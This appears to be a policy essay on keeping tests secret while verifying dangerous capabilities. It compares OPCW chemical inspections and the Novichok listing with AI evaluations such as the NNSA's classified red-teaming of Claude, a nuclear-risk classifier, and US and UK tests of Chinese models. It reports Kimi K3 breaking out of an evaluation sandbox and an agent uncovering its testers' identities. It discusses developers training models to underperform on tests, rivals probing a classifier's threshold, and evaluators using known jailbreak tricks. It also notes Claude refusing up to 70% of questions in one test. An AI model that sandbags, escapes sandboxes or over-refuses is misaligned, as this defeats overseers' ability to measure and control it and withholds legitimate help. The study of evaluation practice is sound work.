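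A laboratory can earn a good mark and still be politically unacceptable. When the United Nations investigated the use of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013, none of the seven approved laboratories in the five permanent members of the Security Council analysed the samples. The OPCW also doesn't publicly disclose which laboratories work on which cases, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

### What the inspectors can miss

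The blinded mode makes results harder to interpret. By October 2008 the OPCW had taken samples during 18 Schedule 2 inspections, according to the cable that Scoop reprinted, and the software had reported matches in 11 of them. Inspectors found an undeclared scheduled chemical in one. The other ten produced false matches, though one of these also involved scheduled chemicals at low levels. Inspectors resolved eight of the ten by checking more closely the spectra or the time the chemicals had taken to pass through the instrument. For the other two they had to consult a commercial library of spectra, with the inspected country's agreement. Eighteen inspections are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show why inspectors sometimes need to see more than a list of matches.

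The opposite error, missing a chemical that is present, is harder to notice. According to the OPCW poster, the database may lack the scheduled chemical that a factory is making. If the factory is making a poison that nobody has listed, the software has no entry to match and displays nothing. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in 2015 that inspections could establish whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete.

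Under the treaty, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. But no member has ever done so, according to the UK government. One possible reason is that making the demand would reveal that a government knew something about the site, just as inspectors in Iraq revealed that they knew something whenever they turned up at an undeclared building.

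### The Novichok agents

The Novichok nerve agents show how long a dangerous chemical can stay off an agreed list. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, and his colleague Lev Fyodorov wrote a newspaper article about Moscow's chemical weapons work. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for divulging state secrets and held him for several days, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’*. They later dropped the case.

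The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, three months after Mirzayanov's arrest. Its schedules did not list the Novichok agents, which Mirzayanov blamed on Russian secrecy. Russia denies ever having had a Novichok programme, but Good Morning America reported that a second Soviet scientist, Leonid Rink, had confirmed Mirzayanov's account.

In March 2018 somebody in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok agent, blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification. The OPCW could do so even though the agent was unlisted, because its laboratories can look for any chemical when they investigate a suspected attack.

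The OPCW's public summary in April confirmed the British identification but did not name the poison. Its name and structure were in a classified report that all member states could read, including Russia. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then claimed that the investigators had really found BZ, an incapacitating agent that the American military had once developed. The OPCW replied that a related substance had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the analysts' work. The public could not judge the dispute because the full results were secret.

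On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made its own proposal. A CBW Events report (2019) from the treaty's annual conference says that Russia objected to the Western proposal on 9 April 2019, and that Burundi objected to the Russian one. Russia later revised its list, and Britain and the United States approved of the revision. Russia dropped its objection once the others accepted its additions.

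The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). This was the first change to the list in the treaty's history, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019).

SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes the result as four new entries. Two cover large families of Novichok agents, one covers a single further Novichok, and one covers two families of carbamates, another type of poison. Member states must now declare work on these chemicals, and inspectors can check it. An American statement carried by HSToday said this would deter further development of Novichok weapons. The change took 13 months, even after an attack in a British city, and came 27 years after Mirzayanov's arrest.

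### Why governments kept quiet

At least some governments preferred not to talk about the Novichok agents in the years before Salisbury. The best evidence is a leaked 2009 cable about meetings of the Australia Group, in which dozens of governments, not including Russia, coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. By then Mirzayanov had published a book about the Soviet programme. The US State Department told its delegates to "avoid any substantive discussion" of the book or of "so-called 'Fourth Generation Agents'".

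A longer set of instructions appears on a blog, Moon of Alabama (2011), which is a weak source, although its text is consistent with the other copy. Delegates were to report anyone who raised the book, encourage that person to leave the matter to experts in their capital, and profess "a lack of familiarity with the issue". If the text is genuine, the Americans thought they could learn something from other governments' questions and did not want to answer them.

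The State Department may have been afraid of spreading knowledge of the weapons. It may also have wanted to conceal what the United States knew about them, and perhaps how it had found out. Either motive could explain the instruction to feign ignorance. If delegates had said instead that the subject was too dangerous to discuss, they would have suggested that the book was accurate, which a reader could not be sure of from the book alone. Official confirmation would have made the book more useful to a would-be poisoner and also revealed American knowledge.

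The formulas for the agents may already have been public by 2009. TASS, the Russian state news agency, cites Russia's Defence Ministry as saying that they appeared in an American handbook in 2007 and in Mirzayanov's book in 2008. It also claims that the OPCW noticed the book and did nothing. Russia has an interest in showing that anybody could have made the poison. If the dates are right, however, the silence of 2009 came too late to keep the formulas out of print, though it could still leave readers unsure whether they had the correct ones.

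The classified report of 2018 fits a fear of spreading knowledge better, because it gave every member government the poison's structure while keeping it from the public. But Britain had already announced that it could identify the poison, so it had much less to conceal. In 2019 the same governments published the new entries in the schedules, so the public could see which families of chemicals they considered dangerous. Fear of spreading knowledge therefore did not outweigh everything else. The attack had made a listing much more valuable, and governments may have accepted a risk that they would have refused ten years earlier.

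The available evidence doesn't show which of the two fears motivated the United States, and it may simply have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia. Internal papers explaining the instructions could settle the matter. Records of what American officials told their closest allies in private would also help. If the officials spoke frankly, they were probably worried about spreading the knowledge more widely, but if they said nothing even to those allies, that would suggest they were protecting a source. The Australia Group is too large to count as a private setting.

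A chemical is added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules only if some government is willing to name it and the others agree. This is why the schedules reveal so little about secret knowledge, and why they left out the Novichok agents for so long.

### A jointly written AI test suite

Two rival governments could apply the same principle to AI by agreeing on a list of dangerous skills, such as giving useful help with a scheduled nerve agent or breaking into a certain kind of network, and writing a test suite for only those skills. The tested state would learn very little from items it had helped to write.

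It could, however, use them to train to the test, which is much less of a problem with chemicals. A factory that knows what the inspectors will look for still has to remove the chemical from its tanks to pass an honest test.

The proficiency tests suggest that publishing the topics but keeping the items secret could reduce this risk. A neutral body could write new items for every test, using only knowledge that both governments had agreed to share. The developer could still train its model to do badly on a whole topic, so the evaluators would need strong elicitation to find out whether the model still had the skill.

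The governments could test the evaluators too. A neutral body might train several models, hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill in some of them, and ask evaluators from both countries to identify those models. Under a rule borrowed from the OPCW, an evaluator who reported a skill that wasn't there would fail. Each government would then have some reason to trust the other's evaluators without knowing their secrets.

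They might also copy the blinded mode by reporting only a pass or fail on each listed skill. This would protect the developer from evaluators who wanted to study the rest of its model. But the OPCW's ten false matches suggest that evaluators would sometimes need to read the model's full answers to see whether a failing mark came from a real danger or a faulty grader. The two governments would be wise to agree in advance on when evaluators could do this.

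Writing the list would be the riskiest stage, because every proposed topic would be a clue to what the proposer knows or fears. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection partly solves this by letting two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Each government could submit its topics and see only those that both had named. The technique would find a match only if both governments described the topic in the same words. A government could also abuse it by submitting topics it only suspected the other knew about, since every match would confirm a suspicion.

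Even a perfect procedure would leave out whatever only one side knows. Suppose each state knows ten dangerous techniques, six of which they share. A joint suite would cover only those six of the 14 techniques they know between them. If the model being tested belongs to the second state, that state can privately test it for the four techniques that only it knows, but nobody will test it for the four that only the first state knows. The model could therefore pass every agreed test and still be able to help with those last four.

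Listing broad topics would narrow this gap, as listing families of chemicals does in the schedules. The governments could list "breaking into a network of this kind" without naming any method, and a machine could check whether the model got in. A model that used one of the secret methods would fail the safety test without either government revealing that it knew the method. This is harder in biology and chemistry, where trying out the model's answer would often be too dangerous, so somebody has to know enough to mark it.

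## US nuclear secrets and the testing of Claude

The American government employs people who know enough about nuclear weapons to grade a model's answers, but it can't show a private company what they know. Many of them work for the national laboratories or for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to see whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Although the agency and the company were partners, they still had to keep secrets from each other.

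### Claude in a Top Secret environment

The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Its specialists did "red teaming", attacking the models to find out how they fail. Anthropic had placed the model in a Top Secret environment and believed nobody had done this with a frontier model before.

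The NNSA had a copy of the model on a classified system, so the specialists could ask it secret questions and judge the replies without anything leaving that system. Ordinary questioning does not change a model's parameters, so even if the NNSA had returned its copy, Anthropic could not have recovered the questions from it, as long as the logs stayed behind and nobody had trained the model on them.

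Anthropic learned only what the NNSA chose to pass on. Even that feedback can be revealing, because an agency that asks a company to fix its model's answers on one topic shows the company that the topic matters. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, so the public does not know whether Claude said anything dangerous. Publishing them would have been risky, since confirming that one of Claude's answers was correct could itself give away nuclear information.

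Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist with a background in nuclear safety, doubts that there was much to find. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter for nuclear conversations is pointless. She is probably right that Claude cannot recite a secret document it has never seen, but it might still help someone by explaining published physics or finding a mistake in their calculation. A weapons specialist would have to judge how far such help would get them, and the findings that might settle the matter are secret.

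### A list of warning signs

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) described the list as controlled but not classified, meaning that the government restricted who could have it, but the engineers who used it did not need access to nuclear secrets.

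Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To check it, the company needed correctly labelled conversations. The NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic did not want to use its customers' chats. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says a company spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for not using the chats.

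The NNSA therefore supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

### What the 96% figure means

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missing 5.2%, and had flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the missed prompts as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the mistake.

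The separate figure of 96%, or more exactly 96.2%, is the share of all prompts that the classifier labelled correctly. It is higher than 94.8% because it includes the benign prompts, on which the classifier made no mistakes. Anthropic did not give the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but the other numbers imply it. If *h* is the harmful share, then:

0.948*h* + 1.00(1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 73%

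A set of 315 prompts would fit all the published figures, though the true counts may differ a little:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Eighty-five benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have a 43% chance of making no errors on 85 of them. If 10 out of 10,000 real conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

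The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic started using it. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming and probably easier to spot than a careful spy's. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

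Anthropic also built both the synthetic prompts and the classifier from material the NNSA had supplied. A question disguised as coursework or spread over many conversations may not resemble any of the examples. If Anthropic calculated the final figures on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier, those figures are probably too high.

Anthropic's figures measure whether a filter detects worrying requests, so even a perfect score would not show how dangerous Claude is. The NNSA's secret red teaming was the dangerous-capability evaluation, and no numbers from it are public.

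### What a rival could learn from the list

The NNSA had protected its secrets in two ways. It questioned the model inside a classified system, where the questions could stay, and then drew on its specialists' knowledge to produce the list of indicators, a less sensitive proxy for use outside that system. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each additional copy of the list would give foreign intelligence services another opportunity to steal it.

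A rival with the list would see which subjects American specialists treat as signs of weapons work. Precise entries would reveal more than broad ones. Suppose again that the rival puts the probability that the Americans know a certain technique at 10%. If an entry names only the broad subject, an agency that knew the technique might include it 60% of the time, and one that didn't know it 50% of the time. Seeing the entry would then raise the rival's estimate only to about 12%. If the entry names an obscure step that an agency would still include 60% of the time if it knew the technique, but only 5% of the time if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 57%, as in the earlier example of a secret test item.

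Broad entries are therefore safer for the NNSA, but Anthropic would want narrow ones. Students and reactor engineers talk about the same broad subjects, so broad entries make a worse classifier.

Omissions are harder to interpret. The NNSA may have left out a subject because it is harmless or because even naming it would help a weapons designer. A country with its own nuclear weapons could compare the list with what its designers know, and a gap around an important step might suggest that the step was left out because it is sensitive. An official who approves the entries one by one could easily miss such a gap, which is visible only in the list as a whole.

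A rival might be able to send the model thousands of slightly different questions, note which ones set off the classifier, and learn roughly which questions the NNSA considers dangerous without stealing anything. Anthropic made this difficult by monitoring only a percentage of Claude's traffic and not telling senders when a question was flagged. If a company used the same classifier to block questions, senders would learn the result for each one.

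### Public tests that leave out the dangerous part

Researchers outside government have built proxies too. An early one was the WMDP benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and Li, Pan and colleagues removed sensitive information before publishing them. They wanted a public test because other researchers could not use private ones to study how to make models safer. The disadvantage is that any developer can train a model on the questions.

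The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. These results were published, but the full set of questions was not put on the open internet, which helps keep the questions out of training data and away from people who might misuse them.

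In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that also has harmful uses. It worked with the government's main civilian centre for testing AI, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says the company held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

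These authors had less reason than a government to worry about revealing what they knew, and a state could probably share such questions with a rival without giving away many secrets. But nobody outside government can tell whether a model that does well on the proxy questions would also do well on the secret ones.

A government could check whether a proxy test tracks its secret test by running both on several domestic models inside its classified facility. If the scores rose and fell together, the proxy would be a reasonable guide for similar models, and the government could send only the proxy abroad. The proxy might fail for a rival's model with very different training data, and it would fail if the rival had trained the model to do badly on it.

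### Classified testing in 2026

The partnership between the NNSA and Anthropic was put in doubt in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, an NNSA spokesperson said in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

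It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued. In the February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading. The table of contents of its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that the tests had ended, because the NNSA could have continued them without Anthropic publishing anything.

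The nuclear laboratories also work with OpenAI. Early in 2025 the company agreed to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models, partly for work on securing nuclear materials. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* says that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety. With clearances, a few of a developer's staff can discuss secrets that their colleagues may not see, but a government is unlikely to clear employees of a developer in a rival state. The agreement covered research use of the models and is not evidence that the NNSA tested them for nuclear dangers as it had tested Claude.

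In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' offensive cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, officials will share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and protect their intellectual property.

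The White House finalised the scheme by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model. An NSA official has since said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

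This kind of secrecy hides the questions from foreign governments and from most people who might find mistakes in them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticised the decision to classify the benchmark. The civilian testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

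The NSA's decisions could still reveal its threshold to people who had never seen the test questions. If it designated one model as covered but not a slightly weaker one, anyone who learned of both decisions would know roughly where the threshold was. Each new decision could narrow the range further.

### Why a rival would keep its model at home

A rival could refuse to put its model in the evaluating state's facility just because the evaluators might copy it. They might also use it to help with cyberattacks. Charnock and colleagues saw this danger in giving a malicious evaluator a version without safeguards. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* that developers often give the American testing centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

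American companies have contracts and courts to protect them from their own government, and some want its business. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies should weigh the implications for intellectual property and competition before giving the government early access.

The United States has been cautious about sharing new AI models even with a close ally. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that American officials wanted time to make sure their own systems were secure. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos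 5.1 model to American organisations. The British institute did test OpenAI's Astra before its release. But a government that makes its ally wait is unlikely to let China run an unreleased American model in a Chinese facility, and China would presumably be just as reluctant to share its own models.

Secure enclaves might one day let evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. In an ordinary classified facility, the evaluators can keep their questions secret only by keeping the model's owner out, so the owner would have no way to check whether they had copied the model.

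## Testing a rival's model through downloaded weights or its own servers

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, and Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models this way. The developer of such a model doesn't need to worry about evaluators copying it. A foreign government can test the model on its own computers without asking permission or showing the developer its questions. If the developer keeps the weights private, evaluators usually have to send their questions to its servers, where it can log every one.

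### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US civilian AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI", so some tests may have been included to make American companies look good rather than because the government feared what they measured.

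CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud-based chips and estimated that the United States led China by roughly eight months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of who ran which model. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent no questions to the two companies' servers or to other companies that host their models. It could not download the American models, so it reached them through cloud services, with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests. CAISI's private questions therefore left its own servers only when it tested American models, though it didn't give secrecy as the reason.

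The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
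| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on.

CAISI's own statistical method allows a rough check of whether GLM-5.2 had an unfair advantage on public questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at:

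p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds were 81.0 / 19.0 = 4.26 and GLM-5.2's were 75.3 / 24.7 = 3.05. The ratio is 1.40, and 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(1.40) gives GPT-5.5 a lead of about 58 points. On the private PortBench, the same calculation gives it a lead of about 278 points. A model that had trained on the public questions would show this pattern.

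But Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about 138 points on the public test and 134 on the private one, so that comparison shows no sign of an unfair advantage. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at rewriting programs. The American models may also have seen the public questions. A single private benchmark is not enough to show that a developer has trained to the test, though CAISI could not have raised the question without one.

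### What the published reports give away

British analysts learned most from the Abwehr's questions by comparing successive lists, and a Chinese reader can compare CAISI's reports in the same way. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) expanded the set of questions it used to measure how often a model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on those talking points. It covers general ability, cyberattacks, attempts to hijack the model while it works as an agent, and the model's willingness to answer dangerous questions about cyberattacks and biology. A reader might conclude that American officials had become less worried about propaganda and more worried about weapons, but CAISI may have kept running the propaganda tests without publishing the results.

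The GLM-5.2 report reveals more about methods. In one private test, CAISI makes 30 openly malicious requests for help with a cyberattack and repeats them with 30 publicly known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. A developer who reads this could train its model to refuse requests that state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 already refused most of CAISI's requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. There is no evidence that Z.ai had CAISI's test in mind, and developers commonly train models to refuse blatant requests anyway.

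CAISI also disclosed its spending limit for each task and which software it used to run the model as an agent. It said it had not tested versions with the built-in refusals removed, though anyone with the weights can remove them. A Chinese official would therefore know that the published scores for willingness to help with attacks are a minimum.

The report's biology section reveals very little. The questions are private, and CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. Scoring accuracy would require an answer key, the part of the test most likely to contain secret knowledge. However, without accuracy scores, the results cannot show whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone make a weapon.

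In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the president's executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally, and two more reports on Chinese models appeared in July. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, the Associated Press reported. In November the administration declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

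Keeping test results secret withholds them from American users as well as from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how they behave. The committee put part of its report in a classified annex, so a Chinese reader can tell that it is withholding something, but not what.

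### Britain's comparison

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and about ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

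On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it can't hack the next machine.

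AISI did not use the Chinese developers' own servers. If it rented access from another hosting company, that company could have seen the tasks, but the developers could not. A government is unlikely to choose a rival's servers to save money. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Evaluators who have downloaded the weights can also try as hard as they like to draw out a model's abilities, without negotiating for access or showing the developer their methods. AISI made no special effort at elicitation in its published comparison, and thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly as a result.

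Anthropic refused to allow testing of Mythos 5.1, but a developer cannot stop a government from testing a model it has already downloaded.

### A test before the weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. They ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations", which they attributed to the model's "hosting setup". They did not say whose computers they used.

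If Moonshot could read the traffic, running only a few tests would have kept it from seeing the rest. A technical limit may also explain the small number of tests, though the institutes managed attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

The testers used ExploitBench, which is public, and The Last Ones. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own report that month, so the same public test can produce somewhat different results. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

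AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released. A state that is waiting for a model's weights can test with public questions first and save its secret ones until it has downloaded the weights. Sending the secret questions to Moonshot's servers would have let the institutes run them at most 11 days sooner.

### What a server log would contain

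A log of a cyber test can contain much more than questions and answers. The simulated network stays on the evaluators' machines, but the model can act only if it receives the output of each command, so all of that output goes to the server running the model. The developer could use it to reconstruct the parts of the network its model explored.

A capable model therefore exposes more of the test than a weak one. If it fails at step 11, the log says little about the remaining 21 steps, but a successful attempt leaves a complete route through the network. Suppose that a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, as Kimi K3 did, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts leaves a complete route in the log is:

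1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

Evaluators repeat a test to get a more reliable score, but each repeat gives the developer another chance to see a complete successful run. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, as the best did in earlier tests, the chance is 97% with three attempts.

Testers could try to hide their identity by using an ordinary customer account. They would then have to test the model with its public safeguards on, and details in the test environment might still reveal who they were. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline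 of some of the institute's research. If the model behind such an agent ran on a rival's servers, the rival could read all of this in its logs.

Running the weights on its own machines keeps a government's tests out of the developer's logs, but test material could still leak. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. An agent with internet access could carry test material out even if its developer never intended it to. A government that wants to keep its questions secret would need to cut the test machines off from outside networks, which is difficult if the task requires the internet.

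### When two companies tested each other

In the summer of 2025, the commercial rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's API and relaxed some safeguards on its own models so that the tests could run.

Both companies published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Most of the tests examined the models' behavior, so the exchange was only partly a dangerous-capability evaluation.

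Each company exposed its questions by running them on the other's servers, and each exposed a less guarded version of its models to a competitor. But they then described many of the tests in public, so the questions can't have been very secret, and the models were already on sale. The companies were under the same courts and had no spies to protect, so they could accept an exchange that the American and Chinese governments might refuse. The exchange shows that rivals will send each other tests when the questions have little intelligence value, as in the chemists' proficiency tests.

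### If China keeps its best models closed

If a state can download a rival's open-weight model and run its secret tests at home, submitting those tests to the rival adds little except the risk of exposing them. The main exception is testing before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a test that finds a danger after release comes too late to prevent it.

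This option may not last for the most capable Chinese models. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping said that China must encourage open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

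The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* describes draft export rules that China published on 16 October. Foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and cloud platforms, but some transfers of the underlying models would need government approval. A model could fall under the rules if its training took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft does not identify. If foreign governments' tests counted, a high score from CAISI could help to prevent CAISI from obtaining the next version's weights.

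Under these rules, evaluators could no longer download the model's weights and would have to test it through the developer's servers. They would have to show the developer their questions, leave out the secret ones, or find secure hardware that both governments trusted.

Beijing was expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year, and they may turn out to be mild. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. But companies have already begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson reported that by mid-November Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of their new models. They link these changes to signals from the Chinese government, not to the American and British evaluations.

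In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would readily build cyberattacks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after reviewing its security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems, but the timing alone doesn't show that Z.ai was responding to CAISI.

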